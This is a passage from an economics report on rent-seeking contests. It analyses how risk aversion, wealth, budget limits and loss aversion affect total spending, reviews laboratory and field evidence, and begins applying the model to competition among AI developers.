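where A₁ is average marginal utility between w₁ and w₁ + V. If w₀ is no more than w₁, the contestant is poorer when it pays than it will be later, whether it wins or loses. A dollar is therefore worth more to it now, and it spends less than a risk-neutral contestant would. With two contestants, square-root utility, a prize of 100 and wealth of 100 in each period, each spends 18.7. They would spend 23.9 if everything happened at once.

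Part of this reduction has little to do with risk. As Menegatti acknowledges, the same curve in such a model describes how much people dislike both gambles and being poor in one period and rich in another. If the two contestants had 300 in the first period and 100 in the second, each would spend 33.8, more than the 25 that risk-neutral contestants would spend, because competing would be a way to move money to a time when they expect to need it more. Contestants who could save or borrow would have less reason to use the contest to do this.

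### Other kinds of risk

Some spending enlarges the prize instead of improving anyone's chance of winning it. For example, a firm might promote a new type of product before it knows who will get the patent. Konrad and Schlesinger show that risk aversion always reduces such spending. Every contestant pays for it but only the winner benefits, so it widens the gap between winning and losing and always increases risk. A risk-neutral contestant with an even chance of winning will spend another dollar this way if it adds at least 2 dollars to the prize. In the square-root example, where each contestant spends 23.9 dollars and ends up with about 176 after winning or 76 after losing, it would have to add at least 2.52 dollars.

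Sometimes contestants divide a prize between them without knowing what it will be worth, as when firms lobby for shares of a fixed number of pollution permits. Guigou, Lovat and Treich (2016), in *Risky Rents*, find that risk aversion always reduces spending here too. They compare spending in these contests to investing, where more risk-averse people put less of their money into risky assets. A contestant gives up a known sum for a share of uncertain value, and that share pays least when the contestant is poorest and most needs the money.

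Suppose two contestants with α = 0.02 spend to win shares of a market that is equally likely to be worth 50 or 150. Each spends 19.2, compared with 25 if they were risk-neutral. If the market is equally likely to be worth 10 or 190, its average value is still 100, but each spends only 8.9.

A riskier prize doesn't always reduce spending, though. Greater uncertainty also makes prudent people want extra wealth as a cushion, and winning a larger share of the prize is one way to get it. Guigou and colleagues show that a riskier prize lowers spending if relative prudence, a measure of how strong this motive is, never exceeds 2. Square-root utility meets this condition, with a relative prudence of 1.5, but contestants whose relative prudence exceeds 2 might spend more.

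### Does wealth raise spending?

Common observations about wealth and competition conflict. Schroyen and Treich (2016), in *The Power of Money*, mention evidence that US senators respond more to richer constituents, but also note that athletes and thieves often come from poorer backgrounds. In their models, greater wealth makes spending a dollar hurt less, but it also makes a money prize less attractive. The effect of wealth therefore depends on whether contestants compete by spending money and whether the prize is money.

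When contestants spend money to win a non-monetary prize, such as prestige, richer contestants spend more. Suppose two rivals have logarithmic utility and each values winning as much as doubling its money. Each then spends about 15% of its wealth, so rivals with 1,000 each spend ten times as much as rivals with 100 each.

When contestants compete through effort for a money prize, wealth has the opposite effect. With the same utility function, a prize of 100 is worth about seven times as much to someone with 100 as to someone with 1,000. If each hour of work is equally unpleasant for everyone, two rivals with 100 each will work about seven times as hard as two with 1,000 each.

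In most of this report's examples, contestants both pay with money and win money, so the two effects work against each other. Under constant absolute risk aversion they cancel out exactly, and wealth makes no difference. With square-root utility, richer contestants spend more:

| Wealth of each of two contestants | Each spends on a prize of 100 |
|---|---|
| 30 | 18.4 |
| 50 | 21.7 |
| 100 | 23.9 |
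| 1,000 | 25.0 |

Risk-averse contestants with 30 can afford the 25 that risk-neutral contestants would spend, but they choose to keep some money in reserve. Their caution acts like a soft budget limit. Schroyen and Treich note that a hard limit can be seen as an extreme case of risk aversion, in which utility bends sharply where the money runs out.

A difference in wealth can also give the richer contestant an advantage. If one contestant has 1,000 and the other has 30, the rich one spends 24.3 and the poor one 16.8, so the rich one wins 59% of the time. The poor contestant spends less than the 18.4 it would spend against an equally poor rival. Schroyen and Treich show that this happens for a wide class of utility functions. If the richer contestant becomes even richer, it spends more and the poorer one spends less.

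In Menegatti's model, the effect of wealth also depends on when contestants have it. More money in the first period raises spending because contestants miss what they spend less, while more money in the second lowers spending because the prize is worth less to them. A firm with plenty of cash now may therefore compete harder than one that expects the same amount later. If second-period wealth becomes uncertain for reasons unrelated to the contest, prudent contestants spend more, because the prize would help them absorb a loss.

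### Contestants who like risk

Jindapon and Whaley (2015), in *Risk lovers and the rent over-investment puzzle*, find that risk-loving contestants, who would pay to take a fair bet, spend more than risk-neutral ones if they are also imprudent. They also find that when there are many such contestants, their total spending can equal the value of the prize.

When there are only two contestants, liking risk does not by itself change how much they spend. Their spending depends on the curvature of marginal utility, not on whether marginal utility rises or falls. If utility is the square of wealth, marginal utility rises in a straight line, so two risk lovers spend exactly V/4 each, the same as two risk-neutral contestants.

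With more contestants, however, each is more likely to lose than to win. Risk lovers mind this less, because a dollar means less to them when they are poor. Ten of them, each with wealth of 100 and utility equal to the square of wealth, would each spend 12.7 competing for a prize of 100. Their total spending of 127 exceeds the prize. Each loses 2.7 on average but still prefers competing to staying out, because it values the chance of a large win.

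## Risk aversion when there are many contestants

Risk aversion can raise or lower spending when there are two contestants, but it always lowers total spending when there are many, and a fairly short formula gives the amount.

Start from the condition for n identical contestants, each with wealth w. Multiplying individual spending by n and dividing by V gives

D = [(n − 1)/n] × A / [(1/n) × u′(w − x + V) + (1 − 1/n) × u′(w − x)],

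where A is again average marginal utility between losing and winning. As n grows, (n − 1)/n approaches 1. Each contestant's spending, x, shrinks towards zero, and so does the weight on winning, which leaves only u′(w) in the denominator. Since A is the utility gained by winning divided by V,

D → [u(w + V) − u(w)] / (V × u′(w)).

This limit is the average value of a dollar of the prize divided by the value of a contestant's next dollar. The average is lower for a risk-averse person, so the limit is below 1. Prudence doesn't matter here. In the earlier examples, two imprudent contestants spent more than two with constant absolute risk aversion of 0.01, even though the imprudent pair disliked a coin toss more. In a very large field, imprudent contestants spend less, with a total of about 58 for a prize of 100, compared with about 63 for the others. Cornes and Hartley prove that once there are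 enough contestants, a more risk-averse field always spends less.

Risk-averse contestants spend less mainly because the prize is so large, compared with what they have, that its last dollars are worth much less to them than its first. Fear of losing the stake has little effect, because each contestant stakes almost nothing.

Under constant absolute risk aversion the limit is

D → (1 − e^(−αV)) / (αV),

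which depends only on α times the prize. The middle column gives a feel for how cautious these people are.

| αV | Sure sum they would accept instead of a coin toss for the prize | D in a very large field |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49% of the prize | 0.95 |
| 1 | 38% | 0.63 |
| 2 | 28% | 0.43 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.20 |

D approaches these limits quickly as the number of contestants grows. With n contestants, D equals the limit multiplied by (n − 1)/(n − 1 + e^(−αV)), so at αV = 1 it reaches 96% of the limit with ten contestants.

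A budget limit works the other way round. For a prize of 100:

| Contestants | Total if risk-neutral | Total with a budget of 10 each | Total with α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 20 | 46.2 |
| 5 | 80 | 50 | 57.9 |
| 10 | 90 | 90 | 60.7 |
| 100 | 99 | 99 | 63.0 |

Once there are ten contestants, the budget limit no longer affects spending, but risk aversion still does. It reduces spending by 8% with two contestants, 33% with ten and 36% with a hundred. Each contestant stakes less as the number of contestants grows, but the prize stays just as large relative to each contestant's wealth.

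### The size of the prize

With logarithmic utility, the limit is (w/V) × ln(1 + V/w), where w is each contestant's wealth and V is the prize. D is 0.69 if wealth equals the prize, 0.24 if it is a tenth of the prize, and 0.95 if it is ten times the prize. The utility function is the same in all three cases, so the differences in D come entirely from the ratio of prize to wealth.

Risk aversion barely reduces spending when the prize is small. Fabella (1992), in *A note on the Tullock dissipation rate*, showed that D approaches its risk-neutral value as the prize shrinks. Using an expansion for small prizes, Hillman and Katz found that risk aversion lowers the limit by approximately αV/2, which for logarithmic utility is half the ratio of prize to wealth. They relied on numerical calculations for larger prizes. Cornes and Hartley derived the general formula and found that it agrees with both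 the approximation and the numerical results.

For very large prizes, total spending almost stops growing. With α = 0.01 it can never exceed 1/α, or 100, whatever the size of the prize or the number of contestants. With logarithmic utility there is no ceiling, but a large field of contestants with 100 each would together spend about 69 on a prize of 100, 240 on a prize of 1,000 and only 462 on a prize of 10,000.

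These results require a single winner. If contestants divide a prize of known size in proportion to their spending, and pay out of the same wealth that the prize adds to, none of them bears any risk. Each then maximises its money, and D is (n − 1)/n whatever the contestants' utility functions.

Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2020), in *Rent dissipation in share contests*, study contests for a shared prize in which contestants value each extra dollar of their share less than the last, but each unit of effort costs them the same. Suppose a share of z is worth √z to a contestant. Five contestants then spend a total of 4 on a prize of 20, but 0.4 on a prize of 0.2, twice the prize's monetary value. Here too, large prizes attract little effort relative to their size. But adding contestants weakens the brake in this case, because each contestant's share gets smaller and the first dollars of a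 share are worth the most. With 500 contestants, total spending on the prize of 20 would be about 50.

The size of the prize can also matter when nobody is risk-averse. *Success functions in large contests* (Azrieli and Chambers, 2024) models a contest with a continuum of participants and many winners. If contestants are risk-neutral and the cost of effort rises with its square, doubling the prize for each winner doubles the ratio of costs to prizes. Costs that rise this way can therefore make larger prizes attract more spending relative to their size, which would offset some of the effect of risk aversion.

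### The boldest contestants set the total

So far everyone has been equally cautious. When contestants differ, the limit isn't an average over all of them, because the most cautious leave.

A contestant spends nothing once its rivals' total spending reaches its drop-out value, [u(w + V) − u(w)] / u′(w). This value is V times the limiting D, so with many identical contestants, total spending rises to about their common drop-out value. Less risk-averse contestants have higher drop-out values, so they keep spending after more risk-averse ones have dropped out.

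With a prize of 100, contestants with αV = 1 have a drop-out value of 63.2. Three risk-neutral contestants would spend a total of 66.7 on their own. Because this is above 63.2, contestants with αV = 1 would spend nothing against them, however many there were, and the total would stay at 66.7. Two risk-neutral contestants would spend a total of only 50 on their own, so contestants with αV = 1 would join in. Ten of them would spend 15.8 between them and bring the total to 62.6. Adding more of them could not raise the total above 63.2.

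Driving out people with αV = 0.5 takes five risk-neutral contestants, and driving out people with αV = 0.1 takes 21. Slightly risk-averse contestants can also drive out more risk-averse ones. For example, three contestants with αV = 0.1 spend a total of 65.5, which is enough to exclude everyone with αV = 1.

Average risk aversion is therefore a poor guide to total spending. Suppose that out of a hundred contestants, half have αV = 0.1 and half have αV = 1. If everyone had the average value of 0.55, they would spend 76 in total. But the more risk-averse half, with αV = 1, stays out, and the other half spends 93 in total.

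With m risk-neutral contestants, D can't fall below (m − 1)/m, the same floor that applies under budget limits with m unconstrained contestants. But a poor risk-neutral contestant still spends its small budget, while a risk-averse one may spend nothing.

Differences in wealth, like differences in temperament, can determine who competes. Suppose everyone has logarithmic utility and the prize is 100. Four contestants with wealth of 1,000 each spend about 73 in total. The drop-out value, the total spending by others at which a person stops competing, is 69 for someone with wealth of 100 and 24 for someone with 10. Both therefore stay out, although either could easily afford a small stake.

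If contestants differ in skill, so that a dollar buys more effort for some than for others, their drop-out values must be compared in units of effort. Suppose each dollar from contestants with αV = 1 counts double, so that their drop-out value is 126 units of effort, compared with 100 for a risk-neutral rival. Three such contestants together spend 53 and produce 107 units of effort, so the risk-neutral rivals drop out. In a large field D is then 0.63, however many risk-neutral rivals would like to compete. Cornes and Hartley show that in general the type with the highest drop-out value in effort sets the limit, provided there are enough of that type. This is certain to be the least risk-averse type only when everyone's money is equally effective.

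In their 2000 paper, Cornes and Hartley concluded that dissipation can be full in the limit even if every contestant is risk-averse. The condition is that risk aversion has no positive lower bound across contestants, so for any positive level of α, a large enough field includes people below it. For example, suppose αV is 1 for the first contestant, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. The first hundred contestants together spend about 98 on a prize of 100, compared with 99 if they were all risk-neutral, and roughly the most cautious fifth spend nothing. As the number of contestants grows, D approaches 1.

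If the contestants' risk aversion has a positive minimum, the limit of D is the value for that minimum. So when contestants are drawn at random from a population, D tends towards the value for the least risk-averse people in it, even if they are rare.

But one or two bold contestants are not enough; more have to keep arriving as the field grows. If exactly two contestants are risk-neutral and everyone else has αV of at least 1.6, the two together spend half the prize and the rest stay out, so D remains 0.5 however large the field is. *Risk Aversion, Heterogeneity and Contests* (Cornes and Hartley, 2003), the published version of this work, also allows contestants to differ in how well they turn effort into a chance of winning.

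For AI developers, this makes the attitude of the several boldest well-funded firms more important than how cautious their owners are on average.

### When nobody drops out

Selection occurs only if a contestant can find that even its first dollar is not worth spending. In a Tullock contest with decisiveness r below 1, that never happens, because smaller sums buy more effort per dollar. At r = 0.5, spending 0.01 buys 0.1 units of effort, or ten units per dollar, while spending 0.0001 buys 0.01 units, or a hundred per dollar. A small enough sum is always worth spending, so every contestant stays in, and cautious contestants still hold down total spending.

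With identical contestants, Cornes and Hartley found that D tends to r times the limit given above. With a mixture, it lies between the values for the separate types. Using their formula, a very large field gives:

| Decisiveness, r | Everyone risk-neutral | Half risk-neutral, half with αV = 1 | Everyone with αV = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.895 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |

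At r = 0.5, each cautious contestant spends about 40% as much as a risk-neutral one, and their presence lowers total spending by a seventh. At r = 0.9, the cautious contestants still compete but spend so little that the total falls by less than 1%. So the exception matters mostly in contests where spending has sharply diminishing returns.

Cornes and Hartley point out that assuming an infinitely productive first unit of effort effectively denies scarcity, though economists often make a similar assumption in growth models. They also show that the assumption is fragile. If effort is measured as √(x + k) − √k instead of √x, for any positive k, the first dollar has only a finite effect. Returns still diminish, but selection works again, and a large enough risk-neutral field spends the whole prize instead of half.

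That result settles the matter only if real contests are large enough for it to apply. With a prize of 100 and k = 0.01, a hundred risk-neutral contestants spend 56 in total and ten thousand spend 87. The change to the formula makes little difference until the field is so large that each contestant spends about a cent or less, so with a hundred contestants the supposedly unrealistic assumption gives nearly the right answer.

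Entry costs are a stronger reason to doubt the exception. Cornes and Hartley found that small entry fees make up for the shortfall that diminishing returns cause. Suppose a contest with r = 0.5 has a prize of 100 and an entry fee of 1. Fifty risk-neutral contestants enter, spend 49 on effort and pay 50 in fees, for a total of 99. Someone with αV = 1 would value a place in this contest at only about 0.4, so the fee keeps them out. Most real contests charge a fee or at least take some time to enter, so selection is probably the more common case. However, it requires enough bold entrants to fill the contest, and a field of ten or twenty firms may not contain that many.

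### Loss aversion as an alternative

The formula allows a rough check of whether risk aversion could explain why lobbyists spend so little. If many identical contestants with logarithmic utility competed for the American sugar subsidies, each would need total wealth of about $15,000 for the group to spend as little as Stratmann estimated.

The gap is smaller in the US lotteries for cellular telephone licences. Cornes and Hartley (2003), in *Loss Aversion and the Tullock Paradox*, cite an estimate by Hazlett and Michaels that applicants used up about 38% of the licences' value in preparing applications. Under logarithmic utility, spending would be this low only if the prize were about four and a half times each applicant's wealth. That is possible for small applicants, but a steady supply of richer ones should have pushed the percentage up.

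Cornes and Hartley doubt that risk aversion is the explanation and propose loss aversion instead. A loss-averse person measures gains and losses from their current position and values a gain at only a fraction θ of an equal loss. In a large lottery contest, D then tends to θ. Experiments suggest that θ is often about one half, so loss aversion could account for up to half the prize going unspent. Firms may behave this way too, because a manager who spends money and wins nothing has to justify the spending more than one who wins.

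This brake doesn't depend on the size of the prize. A person with ample wealth is nearly indifferent to risk over small sums, but a loss-averse person minds even small losses. The brake also works when there are entry fees. If the fees are very small, spending and fees together approach θV for any r below 1.

Loss aversion is just as exposed to selection, though, because a loss-averse contestant drops out when total spending reaches θV. At θ = 0.5, two contestants who weigh gains and losses equally together spend that much, and three spend more. Cornes and Hartley mainly analyse contestants who are all equally loss-averse, so their result is an upper bound on what loss aversion could explain.

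### The cost of bearing risk

When cautious contestants spend a total of 63 on a prize of 100, they gain 37 in money as a group. Their real benefit is smaller, because each of them also bears a risk, and the risk premium has to be subtracted from the gain.

Let c be the sure gain that a contestant would find exactly as good as competing. Its average profit, V/n − x, is c plus its risk premium. Adding up over all n contestants and rearranging gives

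total spending + total risk premiums = V − nc.

In a large field, competing raises a contestant's utility by about (1/n) × [u(w + V) − u(w)] − x × u′(w). This is the value of the small chance of winning minus the value of the stake. But contestants keep spending until the two are nearly equal, so c shrinks faster than 1/n and nc tends to zero. Spending and risk premiums together then use up the entire prize. With α = 0.01 and a prize of 100:

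| Contestants | Spending | Risk premiums | Full cost | Cost if risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46.2 | 24.0 | 70.2 | 50 |
| 5 | 57.9 | 32.4 | 90.3 | 80 |
| 10 | 60.7 | 34.7 | 95.4 | 90 |
| 100 | 63.0 | 36.6 | 99.6 | 99 |

Allard (1999), in *Risk Aversion and the Full-Costs of Rent-Seeking*, argued that it is wrong in principle to count only what contestants spend. He found that when the cost of risk is included, risk aversion substantially increases dissipation instead of reducing it. The table shows the same effect when there are few contestants. Two risk-averse rivals lose 70 from competing, while two risk-neutral ones lose 50. With a hundred contestants the increase is negligible, because risk-neutral contestants already use up almost the whole value of the prize.

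Allard found an exception when strong risk aversion is combined with strong asymmetry. A contest between a risk-neutral rival and a cautious one with αV = 5 suggests why. The cautious rival spends only 3.9, and the risk-neutral one needs just 15.9 to win 80% of the time. Spending comes to 19.8 and the cautious rival's risk premium to 15.4, for a full cost of 35, well below the 50 that two risk-neutral rivals would spend. The cost is lower because the risk-neutral rival can win with little spending and keep an average profit of 64. In a large field, many risk-neutral contestants would compete that profit away.

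Contestants can't avoid the cost by spreading the risk. If each of the hundred contestants in the table sold its stake to thousands of small investors, the risk premiums would almost vanish. But firms run for those investors would spend as risk-neutral contestants do, so total spending would rise from 63 to 99.

Researchers differ somewhat on what a dissipation ratio should measure. Dickson and colleagues also object to comparing money spent with money at stake when utility isn't proportional to money. They propose measuring how far the contest leaves total utility below the best achievable level, a loss that can't exceed 100% on average. Measures like theirs and Allard's are useful for assessing what contestants lose by competing. But if the concern is what the money buys, such as weapons or hurried research, the fall in spending from 99 to 63 is a real reduction, even though it leaves the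 contestants no better off.

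## What experiments and spending rules show

The models assume that contestants work out their best responses correctly. Researchers can test this in the laboratory, where they set the prize and budgets and see what each participant spends. Most participants spend more than the equilibrium amount, so any brake on spending has to counteract a strong tendency to overspend.

Millner and Pratt reported the first experiment of this kind in 1989. Pairs of people competed in a lottery contest for $8, with $12 each to spend. Each would spend $2 in equilibrium, but they spent $2.24 on average, 12% more. Sheremeta's *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (2013) reviewed 30 studies and found statistically significant overspending in 28 of them. The median excess was 72%, and in several experiments people lost money on average.

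Overspending gets worse in larger groups. Sheremeta includes an experiment by Lim, Matros and Turocy in which the prize was 1,000 and each participant could spend up to 1,200:

| Contestants | Each spends in equilibrium | Each spent on average | Total in equilibrium | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 325 | 500 | 650 |
| 4 | 187.5 | 302 | 750 | 1,208 |
| 9 | 98.8 | 326 | 889 | 2,934 |

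People in groups of nine spent as much as people in pairs, although in theory they should have spent less than half as much. Budget limits may therefore restrain spending in large groups more than the theory predicts. In theory, a limit of 200 would have no effect on a group of nine, but it would hold many of them back if people want to spend 326 however many rivals they have.

People may overspend because they enjoy winning. Sheremeta ended an experiment with a contest for a prize of zero, and more than 40% of participants still paid to compete. But enjoyment would have to be very strong to explain all of the overspending. In several experiments with four contestants and a prize of 120, people spent about 43 each instead of the equilibrium 22.5. For 43 to be an equilibrium, the pleasure of winning would have to be worth 109 on top of the prize.

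Mistakes probably account for some of the excess, because they reduce profit only slightly. If three rivals spend 22.5 each, a contestant who spends 45 still makes an average profit of 3, compared with 7.5 for spending 22.5. A contestant who sees only whether it won may take a long time to notice the difference. Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton found in *Information feedback and contest structure in rent-seeking games* that spending settled about 13% above equilibrium when participants got full feedback, but was still 67% above equilibrium in later rounds when they learned only their own results.

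### Larger budgets and a fixed payment

Baik and colleagues tested whether the size of a budget affects spending when theory predicts it shouldn't. Students at the University of East Anglia competed in groups of three for a prize of 180 tokens, worth £5.40. In equilibrium, each student spends 40 tokens. The groups stayed the same for 25 rounds. Participants got a new budget each round and kept whatever they didn't spend. The experimenters paid them their average earnings from five randomly chosen rounds.

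| Treatment | Budget per round | Separate fixed payment | Each spent on average | Total spending divided by the prize, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 0 | 46.4 | 0.77 |
| Medium | 180 | 0 | 69.5 | 1.16 |
| High | 540 | 0 | 45.9 | 0.76 |
| Wealth | 180 | 360 | 46.6 | 0.78 |

In equilibrium, D would be 0.67 in every row. Doubling the budget from 90 to 180 raised spending by half, and then tripling it brought spending back down.

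The first change occurred because the low budget ruled out choices above 90. A budget of 90 should not limit spending, but 29% of individual choices in the medium treatment were above that amount.

To explain the second change, Baik and colleagues ran the wealth treatment. Participants again had 180 to spend per round, but also received a single payment of 360 that they couldn't use in the contest. They spent about as much as people with the high budget, so spending fell because people had more money, not because they had a wider range of choices. The budget also equalled the prize in this treatment, which rules out the idea that a budget of 180 encouraged heavy spending just because it matched the prize.

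Baik and colleagues attribute the fall to risk aversion, because a prize matters less to someone who already has more money. This explanation has some problems. Identical contestants who are risk-averse and prudent should spend less than 40 at any level of wealth, but the average was above 40 in all four treatments (though not significantly so in the high one). With square-root utility and no other wealth, spending would rise slightly, from 36 with a budget of 180 to 39 with a budget of 540. Participants' measured attitudes to risk also had no significant effect on their spending. Baik and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a different measure might have worked better. The fixed payment was also only £10.80, a small sum even for a student. The experiment is good evidence that spare money can lower spending, but it doesn't show why.

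### The argument over the pooled data

Sheremeta had compared 39 results from his 30 studies and reached the simpler conclusion that overspending rises steadily with the budget. If the budget rises by the value of the prize, the excess over equilibrium spending rises by about 43 percentage points. Each additional contestant adds about 20 points.

He explains this with quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people choose better options more often than worse ones but still make mistakes. A larger budget leaves more room to overspend by mistake. In one of his own experiments, four people competed for a prize of 120, and in equilibrium each would spend 22.5. Those with budgets of 60 spent 29.3 on average, and those with budgets of 40 spent 21.0. Choosing amounts at random would give averages of 30 and 20. A budget limit almost twice the equilibrium amount was enough to eliminate overspending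 on average.

In a comment under the same title, Chowdhury and Moffatt (2016) reanalysed the data and let the effect of the budget vary with its size. Their curve fits better than Sheremeta's straight line. Raising the budget from half the prize to the whole prize adds 58 points to overspending. Overspending peaks when the budget is 1.46 times the prize (95% range roughly 1.2 to 1.7) and then declines.

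The researchers were cautious about the decline in spending. The peak is near the top of the range of budgets, so the data also fit a curve that rises and then flattens, as quantal response equilibrium predicts. Among experiments with budgets at least as large as the prize, the downward slope was not statistically significant. The researchers also couldn't weight the results by precision, because many studies didn't report the necessary figures.

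In a further comment, Chowdhury and Marini (2023) added measures of national culture and still found a curve that turns down, but they used the same 39 results, so theirs is not an independent test. Chowdhury and Moffatt also point out that the pooled data record how much people could spend relative to the prize, and so can't separate the effect of a spending limit from the effect of wealth. The evidence that small budgets restrain spending is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence that very large budgets also do so rests mainly on the experiment by Baik and colleagues.

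### How people get their money

*Endowment Effects in Contests* (Price and Sheremeta, 2011) varied when participants received their money. Groups of four competed for a prize of 120 over 30 rounds, five of which counted for payment. Some participants were given 120 to spend in each round. Others were given 600 at the start, equal to five rounds' money, and could also spend up to 120 in any round. Those given money each round spent 42.8 on average, while those given it all at the start spent 52.2, or 22% more. Equilibrium spending was 22.5 in both cases. Price and Sheremeta compare this to a company that wastes money because it has a large cash reserve.

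This seems to conflict with Baik and colleagues, whose participants spent less when they received an extra lump sum. The reason may be that those participants couldn't use the lump sum to compete, whereas here it was the only money they could use. The effect may also not be very stable. *Endowment Origin, Demographic Effects and Individual Preferences in Contests* (Price and Sheremeta, 2012) reports a later experiment at the same university, with the same prize and group size. Participants received a lump sum twice as large but spent only 43.2.

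That later experiment tested whether people are more careful with money they have earned. One group received $20 as a gift. A second earned 85 cents for each addition problem they solved, and a third earned $20 for passing a threshold of solved problems, which the experimenters set low enough that everyone would pass. The three groups spent 43.2, 38.6 and 36.4 on average.

Price and Sheremeta describe this as an 11–16% fall in overspending, but those percentages refer to total spending. Spending above the equilibrium of 22.5 fell by more, from 20.7 to 16.1 in the second group and 13.9 in the third, drops of 22% and 33%. The result for the second group was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Even in the third group, which spent the least, four people together spent 146 on a prize of 120.

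### A contest where people spent too little

In an experiment by Schmidt, Shupp and Walker (*Resource Allocation Contests*, 2003), 44 students competed in groups of four for $72. Each student had $20 and could buy tickets for 25 cents. They spent $9.40 on average, less than the equilibrium amount of $13.50, so D was 0.52 instead of 0.75.

Playing each contest only once is unlikely to be the reason, since people in other one-shot experiments overspent heavily. Kong (2008), in *Loss Aversion and Rent-Seeking*, suggests that the students' small budget may be responsible. It was above the equilibrium amount, so it should not have mattered in theory, but it left little room for overspending. A random choice between $0 and $20 would average $10, close to what the students spent.

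The only other study in Sheremeta's survey without significant overspending, by Shogren and Baik, also used a budget smaller than the prize. Sheremeta attributes both results to the budget limit, but this fits Shogren and Baik's result less well. Their participants could spend up to 24, so random choices would average 12, yet they spent 8.11 on average, almost exactly the equilibrium of 8. Kong notes that the participants had a table showing the average payoff from every combination of choices. Understanding the contest may have done more than the budget limit to prevent overspending.

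To test how risk affects spending, Schmidt and colleagues had each student make choices in three contests. One had a single prize of $72 and another had three prizes of $24. In the third, the students shared $72 in proportion to the tickets they bought. A risk-neutral person should buy 54 tickets in all three. On average, the students bought 37.6 in the first, 39.5 in the second and 44.4 in the third. Spending was lowest in the riskiest contest, as expected from cautious people, but the differences were not statistically significant. In a version published ten years later, Shupp, Sheremeta and colleagues (2013) also found that the single-prize contest attracted the least spending.

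But risk aversion alone can't explain the choices. The third contest involved no draw, so in the standard equilibrium everyone buys 54 tickets, whatever their attitude to risk. Nobody bought 54, and purchases ranged from 0 to 80.

Random mistakes alone can't explain it either. Students who bought many tickets in the single-prize contest also tended to buy many in the three-prize contest, with a correlation of 0.80, whereas independent mistakes would produce no correlation. Schmidt and colleagues roughly reproduced the choices with a model that combined mistakes with different attitudes to risk. In their estimated model, a quarter of the students liked risk.

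### Do cautious people spend less?

Other experiments compare cautious participants with bolder ones. In 1991 Millner and Pratt repeated their $8 contest and found that less risk-averse people spent $2.45 on average. More risk-averse people spent less, but according to Kong they still spent about $2, which is what a risk-neutral person would spend in equilibrium. Their caution therefore only offset the usual overspending.

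Kong tested loss aversion in a similar way. She asked people how much money they would accept to give up a mug, a notebook and a box of chocolates, and how much they would pay to get them. She classed people as more loss-averse if they demanded much more than they would pay. She then formed groups of three that competed for a prize of 200, where equilibrium spending without loss aversion is 44.4. Cornes and Hartley's model of loss aversion predicts spending of about 44 in the less loss-averse half and 36 in the other half. The less loss-averse half spent 80.6. The other half spent less, but more than predicted, and the difference between the halves shrank as people gained experience.

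Sheremeta lists several more experiments in which risk-averse people spent less. In Price and Sheremeta's 2011 experiment, they spent less if they received their money round by round, but not if they got it all at once. Together with the null result of Baik and colleagues, these findings suggest that risk aversion lowers spending in the laboratory, but not reliably, and usually by less than the amount people overspend.

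### Brazil's campaign limits

Field studies of contests rarely measure effort directly, but a change in the law can show how a spending limit affects who competes. Brazil introduced spending limits in mayoral elections, set by a formula with a sharp break in it. *Money and Politics* (Avis, Ferraz and colleagues, 2022) uses that break to separate the effect of stricter limits from other differences between towns. Stricter limits attracted more candidates, who were less wealthy on average and relied less on their own money. The stricter limits also made mayors less likely to win re-election.

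In a 2017 draft, Avis and colleagues interpreted these results with a contest model. The lottery contest suggests why entry matters for total spending. Suppose an office is worth 100 and running for it costs 8 before any campaigning. Without a limit, three candidates enter and spend 22.2 each, for a total of 66.7. A fourth would stay out because its expected profit before the entry cost would be only 6.25, less than the 8 needed to enter. With a limit of 15 each, four candidates can each expect a profit of 10 before the entry cost, so a fourth joins and the total is 60.

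The limit cuts campaign spending by a third per candidate but by only a tenth in total. If the cost of running is included, the total rises slightly, from 90.7 to 92. The Brazilian results are strong evidence that spending limits encourage entry, so a forecast that assumes a fixed number of contestants will probably overstate how much a limit saves.

### From students to contests worth billions

The stakes in these experiments were very small. In Price and Sheremeta's, the prize of 120 was worth $2. Someone who spent twice the equilibrium amount would lose 7.5 cents on average, and only one round in six counted, so the expected cost of the mistake was just over a cent. People competing for billions have far more reason to calculate carefully, and they can hire others to help.

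Companies and governments also rarely leave spending decisions to one person. Sheremeta reports that pairs of people who made decisions together spent 25% less than individuals. He also cites an experiment in which rivals who could communicate usually agreed to spend almost nothing. Companies and governments can talk to their rivals too, although competition law restricts what companies may agree to.

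Who takes part also affects the results. In Price and Sheremeta's 2012 experiment, women spent 45.5 on average and men 36.3, a larger difference than the one between participants who were given their money and those who earned it. Chowdhury and Marini note that all 30 studies in the pooled data come from five Western countries. The direction of a treatment effect is therefore more likely to hold elsewhere than the exact amount of overspending.

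Small stakes are an even bigger problem for evidence on risk aversion, which matters mainly when the prize is large compared with a contestant's wealth. If contestants have logarithmic utility and $10,000 each, risk aversion would lower total spending on a $72 prize by less than half a percent in a contest with very many contestants. So when cautious students spend less in a contest for $8, the cause is probably closer to loss aversion. Laboratory experiments can hardly test how much risk aversion would restrain someone competing for a prize many times their wealth.

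Dickson and colleagues argue that their model, in which people overspend on small prizes and underspend on large ones, can explain both heavy spending in the laboratory and the small sums that interest groups spend on lobbying.

Budget limits are also stricter in the laboratory than in most markets, because participants can't raise money from outside. Price and Sheremeta thought in 2012 that tight limits were very unlikely to prevent overspending in competitive capital markets, where borrowing is relatively easy.

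## Does the supply of capital limit AI developers?

In the contest model applied to AI, the developers are the contestants and the prize, V, is the extra profit from having the leading AI. They spend money on chips, data centres and researchers, and their budget limit is the amount they can earn, borrow or raise from investors.

Contest models fit the AI race only loosely. To begin with, nobody knows how large the prize is, and several firms may share it. OpenAI and Anthropic both earn billions from their models, and Google's latest model is gaining market share too, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Sharing the prize doesn't necessarily change how much risk-neutral firms spend, but risk aversion restrains firms much less when each is sure of a share.

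Much of the spending is also productive. A data centre that serves paying customers earns money even if its owner never takes the lead. Suppose a developer gets back a fraction g of each dollar from ordinary sales, whoever wins. The dollar then really costs it 1 − g, and each of n identical developers spends

x = (n − 1)V / (n²(1 − g)).

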